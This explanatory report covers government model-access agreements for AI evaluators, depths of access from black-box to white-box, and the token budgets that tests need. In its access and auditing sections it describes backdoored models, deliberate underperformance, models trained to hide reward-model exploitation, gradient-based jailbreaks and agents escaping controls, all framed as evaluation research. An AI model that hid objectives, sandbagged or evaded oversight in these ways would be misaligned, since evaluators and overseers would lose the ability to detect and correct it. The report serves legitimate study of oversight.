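# Model access agreements for government AI evaluators: depth of access, computing and confidentiality

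## What is a model access agreement, and who signs one?

A model access agreement sets the terms on which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model lets an evaluator, often a government body, test the model. The terms may be set out in a memorandum, a contract or a law. Governments want access because the most capable models, usually called frontier models, may help people break into computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons, and outsiders have few ways to check a developer's claims about what its model can do. Most agreements provide for pre-deployment access, meaning access before the model's public release, because testing is most useful to governments while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Developers grant this access voluntarily in the United States and the United Kingdom, but European Union law allows the European Commission to demand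 access to some models.

### The course of an evaluation

Fable 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic, went through government testing before its release in 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company said it spent thousands of hours testing the model's safety systems with the US government, the UK's testing body and other groups. Anthropic's statement covers the testing and what came after release. The steps before testing are largely administrative and probably ran much as they do for other models.

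An evaluation begins when the developer tells the testers that a model is coming and roughly when it will be ready. The testers use the time until then to choose their tests and find specialists, since a test on pathogens needs biologists and a test on hacking needs people who can judge whether an attack would work. The developer normally sets the release date, so late notice leaves the testers less time.

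The two sides then settle which version of the model the testers will receive. Every version has weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. The developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking certain inputs or outputs with classifiers, and monitoring users. Testers need the version that the public will get if they are checking whether the safeguards hold, as in the Fable 5 work. When they want to know how much the model could help an attacker, they ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. If training continues during the tests, the released model may differ from the one they tested.

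The testers then receive credentials. In the simplest arrangement, these are accounts or keys that let them send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Much of the testers' work is elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a hacking task on the first attempt may succeed with clearer instructions, better software tools or more computing. If the testers skip elicitation, a failed task is weak evidence that a determined user would fail too.

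The testers report their findings to the developer in private, and the developer decides what to fix. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) records that both companies described concrete security improvements after research and evaluations by the US and UK testing bodies. The companies chose to make those improvements and to write about them. After the fixes, the developer releases the model, often with a system card, a document that summarises the developer's own tests and sometimes the government's.

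Publication by the government is the least certain step. The US testing body used to publish some of its results, but *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays an account from people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the body to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models.

On 12 June 2026, after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model by any foreign national, and the company switched it off for all users. Anthropic understood the order to be based on a reported way around the model's safeguards, which it considered minor and already known. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that access returned around 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Joint testing before release had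 not protected the company from government action afterwards. This is consistent with what the US government has announced about its agreements, which provide for evaluation and feedback and do not mention approving a release.

### The bodies that test

In the United States, developers sign with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded the center as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but it signed its 2026 agreements as CAISI.

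The centre is small and unsettled for the task. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the post within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that the centre has no permanent legal standing, because Congress has passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. Control also appears to be moving to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carries an October 2026 report that three of the centre's senior officials will answer to the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics quoted by Associated Press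 fear that political officials could alter or mute findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. This is a practical difficulty for developers, because the body that signed their agreements may soon have different managers with different priorities.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group set up in November 2024 that brings in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A civilian measurement agency would struggle on its own to assess a model's answers about nuclear weapons, for example, and much of the material needed to judge them is secret.

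The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and defends government networks, has been on the taskforce from the start. Its expertise matters most in tests of cyber capabilities. Its AI unit is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance that the unit wrote with CAISSI and the US cybersecurity agency for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation. NIST's announcements of the access agreements do not name the NSA, so they do not show what it does in a particular evaluation.

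The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It tests models and conducts research, but cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator among these bodies. It supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

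Developers also let private firms evaluate their models. The Associated Press notes that these firms depend on the goodwill of the developers they assess, who can limit their access or do without their evaluations.

### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2026

The first commitments were political ones, made at a session of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. A group of governments and leading developers supported a plan for governments to help test new frontier models before and after release. The companies in the session included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The plan did not specify how long testers would have access to a model or which version they would see.

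The Biden administration had meanwhile collected voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies. On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to FedScoop, these went deeper than the commitments because they let the government review the models themselves. Each was a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intended cooperation that courts usually cannot enforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each MoU set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback, working closely with its British partner. The two institutes had their own MoU to support this joint work.

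The British government has released more text than the American government, though on a different subject. Its memoranda with Anthropic, published in February 2025, and OpenAI, published in July 2025, are mainly about economic growth and the use of AI in public services, with shorter passages on security research with UK AISI. They create no legal obligation and contain no timetable for testing or list of the versions that the institute may examine. Google DeepMind announced a memorandum with UK AISI on safety and security research in December 2025. Microsoft followed in May 2026 with an agreement on testing and evaluation. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* describes it as similar to the agreement Microsoft had just made with CAISI. Microsoft said the work with UK AISI would include tests of its frontier models and assessments of their safeguards.

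CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, a day after reports that the White House was considering a review of new models before release. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The updates brought those agreements into line with directives from the Commerce Secretary and with America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy document of July 2025.

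Meta joined the Bletchley session in 2023 but was still outside the American arrangements in June 2026. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, called the company the lone holdout among major US developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) describes a White House call for Meta to submit its models. Seven weeks before Stanciuc's article, Tom's Hardware had prematurely concluded that every major US frontier laboratory was taking part.

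### What the published terms contain

Most public knowledge of the American terms comes from one page, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It discloses that:

- CAISI may evaluate models before they are publicly available, assess them after deployment and carry out other research
- developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that CAISI can measure capabilities and risks related to national security
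- evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce
- the agreements support testing in classified environments
- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

These terms are broader in some respects than those of 2024. The public description now includes classified testing and the aim of informing the government about the state of international AI competition. The 2024 announcement mainly covered safety risks and close work with the British institute. The 2026 text does not mention the institute, but this does not prove that the cooperation had ended. The two bodies had worked together on the 2025 security tests.

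The word "frequently" describes a practice and leaves open whether a developer must supply a version without safeguards when CAISI asks for one. The figure of 40 comes without a list of models or dates, and it doesn't separate tests done before release from those done after. The tests could therefore range from short checks of released products to long examinations of unreleased ones.

The announcement is silent on much that a contract lawyer would look for first. It does not give:

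- the notice that a developer owes before a release, or the number of days that CAISI then has
- the models that fall under the agreement, and who decides whether a new version counts as a new model
- the depth of access to the weights and other internals, and the amount of computing available for tests
- the rules on who may see the results and who may publish them
- the consequences of a serious finding, including whether the developer must delay release
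- the way in which either side may end the agreement.

The agreements may well cover several of these points. NIST has described them as flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI, which could mean that the details are in separate plans for each evaluation. But neither of its announcements includes the text of an agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which practices are firm commitments and which are informal.

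On 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department's link to the announcement stopped working and later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department gave no immediate explanation. The announcement is available on NIST's site.

The best-documented attempt to obtain official papers concerns a related document, the voluntary framework for early government access to the most cyber-capable models under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, a refusal also reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses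 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 30 records on 60 pages in the government's index, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The request did not cover CAISI's agreements with developers, so the outcome does not show whether a request for those would fail. But the government cited national security and commercial confidentiality, which suggests that such a request would meet similar objections.

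### Memorandum, research contract and statutory duty

The legal form of an agreement matters most when a developer refuses a test. Under a memorandum, the test does not take place and the developer faces no penalty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the new memoranda in 2024 with a safety bill that California was considering, which would have penalized violations. A government can still apply pressure in public, as the White House did with Meta, and a developer may value early warning of a flaw or good relations with officials. These incentives are weakest when a company has the most to lose from a test, for instance if it expects a bad result just before an important release.

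A research contract binds both sides to a defined piece of work. It can specify who supplies the model, staff and equipment, who owns the results and how the project ends. US federal laboratories often use a standard form, the cooperative research and development agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes joint work under a research agreement, in which Scale AI and the government centre developed 600 chemistry questions for testing models. Scale supplied expertise in building tests. A developer could use a similar agreement to supply a model.

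A developer can decline to sign a contract as freely as a memorandum, but a signed contract may give the government a claim for breach if the company promised access to a particular model and then withholds it. The remedy depends on the contract's terms and may be little more than ending the project. Courts are often reluctant to order a company to keep cooperating, and a ruling could come long after the model's release. A contract for one model does not entitle the evaluator to the next one unless its terms say so.

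When the law requires a provider to give access to its model, the regulator does not need the provider's consent. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may require access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and may fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover companies that would never have given access voluntarily. The regulator must still make a lawful request and have staff who can use the access.

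The June 2026 order against Anthropic fits none of these three forms. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes it as a letter under export-control law that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because, it said, it could not separate foreign users from others at short notice. A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mondaq calls it novel for the government to claim authority over a model and over providing access to it.

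The letter restricted who could use the models and gave no evaluator a right to test them, but it does affect how voluntary an access agreement is. A US developer that declines one faces no penalty for the refusal itself, but the government has shown it can take a product off the market by other means. There is no evidence that the government used the letter to punish a refusal to test, and Anthropic had cooperated. Anthropic objected to the procedure. In the statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

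## What can evaluators find out at each depth of access?

NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements leaves out how much of a model the government's testers may examine. Their level of access affects how useful their results are. Testers who can only send prompts and read replies may discover that a model gives dangerous help, but they will struggle to show that it never does. Testers who can retrain the model or read its internal calculations have more ways to find out whether it gives such help.

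*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can grant into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Model access has three depths. With black-box access, testers see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). White-box access gives full access to the internals. Seeing a model's written reasoning and testing a version without refusal training both count as black-box access in this scheme, because testers still see only outputs. But they let testers investigate different questions than an ordinary account does, and a developer can grant either one without the other.

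### Why black-box testing came under criticism

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what auditors could do with each kind of access, and started the present debate. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of leading models had received black-box access and a small amount of documentation. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

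A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. An extreme case is a backdoor, where someone has trained the model to misbehave when the input contains a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. A finite set of queries can prove that a failure exists, but testers need further assumptions about the model to prove that there is none.

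Testers who can see only the whole system face other problems. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, they cannot tell which part of the system stopped it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those answers.

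With white-box access, testers can use gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. Gradients let them search for a harmful input step by step instead of by trial and error. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then entering the same text into the closed models. This supports the claim that gradients find failures that people typing prompts would miss, but it also means that black-box testers can get some of the same benefit by using open models.

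Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. A tester who can read activations, the values the model computes while processing a prompt, can try to train a classifier on them to detect whether the user seemed conservative or liberal. If no classifier can detect this, the model probably isn't using that information. Such a failure is better evidence than many harmless conversations, although a stronger classifier might have succeeded.

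The paper reviews other people's research and does not compare results from the same audit run at several depths. Some of its strongest evidence comes from image models, where gradient-based attacks are easier than on text. It shows that deeper access makes more tests possible, but not how much more a competent auditor would find. Researchers have begun to measure that with models that contain a planted fault.

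### Black-box access

At this depth, the developer gives evaluators an account or key that works before the model's release. It may also provide checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and a way to turn off the input and output classifiers. This addresses part of Casper and colleagues' complaint, because evaluators can compare replies with and without the classifiers.

Testers can now run sets of questions, look for jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and give the model practical tasks with software tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. Repeated queries are easy to make, the method works on any kind of model and, if testers get the version that the public will get, the replies reflect how the system behaves in practice.

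If a model gives a dangerous answer, evaluators have solid evidence that it has the dangerous knowledge, whatever their depth of access. A failure to give one is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or have refused, or the evaluators may have prompted it poorly. Black-box tests can also miss a model deliberately performing worse than it could.

### Black-box access with chain of thought

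Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The developer has to supply the raw text, since a summary could omit important details. Evaluators can then check whether a model that gave a wrong answer was trying to answer correctly or deliberately underperforming. They can also look for dangerous patterns of reasoning that do not appear in the final answer.

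*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides some evidence of how much this helps. In one experiment, an AI auditor tried to identify biases that researchers had trained into models. The researchers looked at the cases in which each model had chosen the biased answer and counted how often its reasoning openly used the bias. Black-box audits went better on models whose reasoning did this more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

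A model can act on something that its written reasoning leaves out, so reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is only weak evidence that the model has none. Testers could judge this evidence better if they knew what the developer had done to keep the reasoning faithful, which Charnock and colleagues list among the facts that a developer could disclose.

### The helpful-only model

At this level the developer supplies the helpful-only model, the version without refusal training, alongside the public one. Testers can put the same questions to both and use the difference in results to estimate how much the safeguards prevent.

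Governments care about what a model can do without its safeguards because safeguards sometimes fail. A jailbreak may appear a week after release, or a thief may copy the weights and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues point to cases where developers published only results from tests with the safeguards on. Such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

Testers depend on the developer's account of how it made the helpful-only version. That version may still refuse some requests, for example because of its training data, and differences in training may have left it slightly weaker or stronger than the released model. Poor elicitation can also make its score too low.

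### Grey-box access and fine-tuning

Grey-box access covers several permissions that a developer can grant separately:

- fine-tuning on the testers' own data, without a filter that rejects harmful examples
- the probabilities behind the model's choice of words
- control over how the model picks among likely words
- the scores that safety classifiers give to prompts and replies
- some of the model's activations.

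Access to a model's token probabilities helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. A language model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, but an ordinary user sees only the one it picks. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who asks 1,000 times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999^1,000). A tester with access to the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if it never appears. This works best for short answers with fixed wording, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. An open question has too many possible dangerous answers for a tester to add up all their probabilities.

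Fine-tuning lets testers look for harmful abilities that the developer tried to train out of a model, since such training often only suppresses them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training. Testers who can fine-tune the model don't have to rely on the developer to produce a good helpful-only version. They can also imitate an attacker who has stolen the weights, or a customer who has bought a fine-tuning service. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that publishes a standard for outside evaluations, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access wherever users will have it.

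Fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal knowledge it already had. If testers train a model on virology papers and its answers on virology improve, they have not shown that the original model had the knowledge. They can reduce this problem by using few examples and keeping the tested facts out of them.

Researchers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning needs white-box access or something close to it. Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box unless testers can also write their own loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error during training. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" without listing the permitted operations might therefore leave out fine-tuning, the most useful one. Even if testers can use every grey-box operation, they may learn that a behaviour exists without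 learning what inside the model produces it.

### White-box access

The developer gives testers the weights, activations and gradients, or lets them run their own programs on these while the model stays on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that allows any operation except copying the model. Testers should also be able to examine the safety classifiers separately.

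They can then use gradients to search for harmful inputs. They can also change the activations directly, without looking for a prompt that would have the same effect. A model that stays safe has passed a harder test than a list of prompts, but a failure may involve an internal state that no user could cause.

Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare testing without it to doing biology without a microscope. The techniques they describe include sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often name. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Evaluators can also look for gradient patterns that suggest a backdoor, or change one activation to see whether the answer changes. Several techniques work with access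 to one layer at a time, so a developer could permit them without giving access to the whole model.

Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. White-box techniques may also identify a feature that seems to represent deception but has little influence on what the model does, and researchers cannot yet fully explain how any large model reaches its answers.

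### Information access

Information access concerns documents and data, and Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access. The developer shares facts about the training data, the way it will deploy the model, its own test results and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe three degrees of disclosure for each. For internal test results they are:

- minimal: statements about what the developer's tests found, which may be no more than a yes or no
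- substantial: the methods, sample sizes and margins of error
- comprehensive: full reports, with transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards.

OpenAI once made a minimal disclosure of this kind to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The statement was useful, but METR could not check it. With the full reports, an evaluator could see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and could spend its time on risks the developer had not covered.

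Training data can help in a similar way. Evaluators can use a list of excluded topics to see where a model is likely to be ignorant, and search a copy of the data to check that the exclusion worked. The data may also explain strange behaviour they saw in tests. But documents cannot replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that some backdoors would be very hard to find through black-box queries even for an evaluator who had the whole dataset. Evaluators also have to trust that the documents are complete, and they need time to read them.

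| Access | What the developer hands over | Tests that become possible | What stays unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An account or key, perhaps with checkpoints and a switch for the classifiers | Question sets, jailbreak attempts, practical tasks | Whether a failure means inability, refusal or poor prompting |
| Black-box with chain of thought | The raw written reasoning as well | Reading why the model failed or refused | Whether the reasoning leaves something out |
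| Helpful-only model | A version without refusal training | Measuring ability directly, and estimating what safeguards prevent | Whether the public version's safeguards hold, and whether testers reached the model's full ability |
| Grey-box with fine-tuning | A fine-tuning service, token probabilities, classifier scores, some activations | Reviving suppressed abilities, estimating rare answers | What inside the model causes a behaviour, and whether fine-tuning taught something new |
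| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, held directly or used remotely | Gradient searches, changes to activations, interpretability | What many internal features mean, and whether they affect behaviour |
| Information access | Facts about data, deployment, internal tests and safeguards | Better-aimed tests, checks on the developer's claims | What the model does in practice, and whether the documents are complete |

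### An example: the refused biology question

Suppose testers give a model a faulty laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous virus and ask it to find the mistake. The model replies that it cannot help. The testers want to know whether it is unable to find the mistake or is only refusing to.

The wording of a model's reply is a poor guide to whether the model is unable to answer or is refusing. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), inability and refusal can occur in the same response, and the form of the output does not reliably separate them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge and refusal separately because a model may know hazardous facts and still decline to give them. Testers with black-box access can rephrase the question many times. If one version gets a correct answer, the model is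 able to answer. If none does, the testers still don't know whether it is unable or refusing.

Switching off the classifiers removes one possible cause. The chain of thought may then show that the model can solve the problem, if the model identifies the mistake there before refusing. But often the model will decide that the request is dangerous and stop reasoning without attempting the problem.

Access to the helpful-only model is the first level at which testers can directly distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that will not. They ask the same question, and a biologist checks the answer. If the answer is correct, the public version was very probably refusing. A wrong answer suggests inability, but the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The best check on this is to fine-tune the model on harmless laboratory problems in the same format and ask again. If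 it still fails after a serious effort with good tools, the testers have a reasonable case that it cannot do the task.

White-box access could add supporting evidence, for instance if the model's activations differ between correct and faulty procedures. With information access, evaluators might learn why the model failed, for example that the developer had removed virology papers from the training data. They can make the basic distinction without either. If a government mainly wants to know what a malicious user could do with a model, its evaluators could answer most of that question with a helpful-only version and permission to fine-tune it.

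### Two scales with similar names

Charnock and colleagues group the kinds of access into three Access Levels. AL1 is black-box access, including to the chain of thought and a helpful-only version of the model, with minimal information. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and more detail on internal tests, and they suggest it for models with a significant jump in capability. AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation results. They match the levels to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though that wording can be read in other ways.

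The levels are less uniform than their short descriptions suggest. AL1 already includes fairly detailed information about safeguards. AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1 does, because no leading developer appears to have given outside evaluators more than that. The paper describes AL2 as within reach of developers today.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published a different scale the same month, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support in a company as a whole, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the leading companies, in which auditors use more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them.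 AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

AL3 and AAL-3 are therefore not equivalent. An evaluator could hold a model's weights without knowing who inside the company can use it, and an auditor could interview staff and read board papers without learning whether the model can help build a weapon. The agreements governments have signed are mostly about testing models, so they are closer to the Access Levels.

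The two papers also share authors, including Casper, and Tlaie co-wrote both the taxonomy and the paper on deeper evaluations. Much of the published case for deeper access comes from a fairly small group of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

### The hidden-objective experiment

The best-known test of the argument is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). One group of researchers trained a model to have a secret objective, and other teams tried to find it. In this setup, called an auditing game, the first group can check the auditors' answers because it knows the objective.

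The objective was to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training. These mistakes lead a reward model to favour some answers for bad reasons. The researchers trained their model to exploit them, and then trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. The auditors also used behavioural tests and interpretability tools.

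This result looks like strong support for information access, which is awkward for developers who guard their training data closely, but it comes from one experiment with one model, and only one team went without the data. Teams differ in skill and may differ in their other tools, so the result cannot show that the data alone made the difference. A planted objective may also be unusually easy to trace, because somebody had to create the material that planted it. An objective that emerged by accident during ordinary training might not be traceable to any such material.

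A human team cannot play the same game twice because it would already know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents took the place of human teams. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. In one attempt, interpretability evidence led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further tests confirmed it.

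Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to the agents' success. This supports the result from human auditors but is not independent evidence, because the agents investigated the same game. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their scores. The agents also had trouble keeping track of long investigations, a problem that human auditors are less likely to have.

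### Does deeper access add too much risk?

Deeper access gives outsiders more to leak or misuse. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several developers might carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. Black-box access avoids some of these risks, which is one of the arguments for it in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

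Charnock and colleagues think technical protections, confidentiality agreements and controls on who sees what can probably contain the risks. Casper and colleagues add that developers already face a similar danger from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. These are fair points, but some of the protections are unfinished. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access flexible, comprehensive and secure. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer testing on the developer's premises but consider it unfeasible for now.

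The objection is weak against chain-of-thought and helpful-only access. Both leave the weights where they are, and a government cannot properly measure a dangerous ability when the model's refusals mask it. Fine-tuning carries more risk, but some developers already sell it to customers and filter the data. The objection is strongest against giving testers a copy of the weights, because a leak would be irreversible and the extra benefit is still uncertain.

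### Are interpretability methods ready?

The uncertainty is partly about interpretability. In the largest of these comparisons, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained it not to disclose that behaviour. An AI investigator then examined each version 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per attempt.

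With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best three tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They generated many varied prompts and then used the model in unusual ways, such as writing the opening words of its reply or making it compose the user's next message. A standard chat account may not allow this, but an agreement could include such controls without exposing anything inside the model.

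The white-box tools did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they slightly worsened the investigator's performance. One tool, which adjusted activations to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed false leads.

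These results are a good reason to expect little from interpretability alone. They may still understate its value, because the tools sometimes produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a human specialist might have done better. All the tests also used models with narrow, deliberate training, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise on their own.

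Evaluators can use deeper access for fine-tuning, token probabilities and gradient searches even while interpretability is immature, because none of these requires understanding what the model's features mean. Testers would also rarely use white-box tools alone. *How to train your model organism* recommends assessing them in combination with black-box results, since an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly prompt the model too. In Sheshadri and colleagues' results, no black-box or white-box tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that were hardest to audit, so their figures don't show that black-box testing is enough.

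## How much time and computing does a credible test need?

Testers with the right kind of access can still underestimate a model if they stop it too soon. Many tests of hacking ability use agents, which are models that repeatedly run a command, read the result and choose the next step. An agent can continue for hours at a growing cost, so testers set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A model that runs out of tokens just before finishing an attack can get the same score as one that couldn't start it.

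The score also depends on the number of attempts, the software tools the model can use and the hours staff spend improving the set-up. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a single attempt on a small budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

### What larger token budgets reveal

Until late 2025, testers lost little by keeping token budgets small, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens mostly added cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, found that this had changed. UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and let the models summarise their earlier work so that they could continue. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million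 to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of the tasks.

Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size requires more additional tokens than the last. An improvement that takes 5 million extra tokens when the budget is 5 million takes 50 million extra when the budget is 50 million.

UK AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the best models' horizon at 80% reliability was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the suite, as UK AISI described it in May, was about 12 hours long.

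UK AISI keeps the 2.5 million-token limit in its long-running series because, without it, recent models succeed too often for their horizons to be calculated. But the limit also understates what models can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. The low budget is useful for comparing models over time, but a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs results from the high budget.

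Small token budgets also understate the progress between models, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released in the year to July, UK AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

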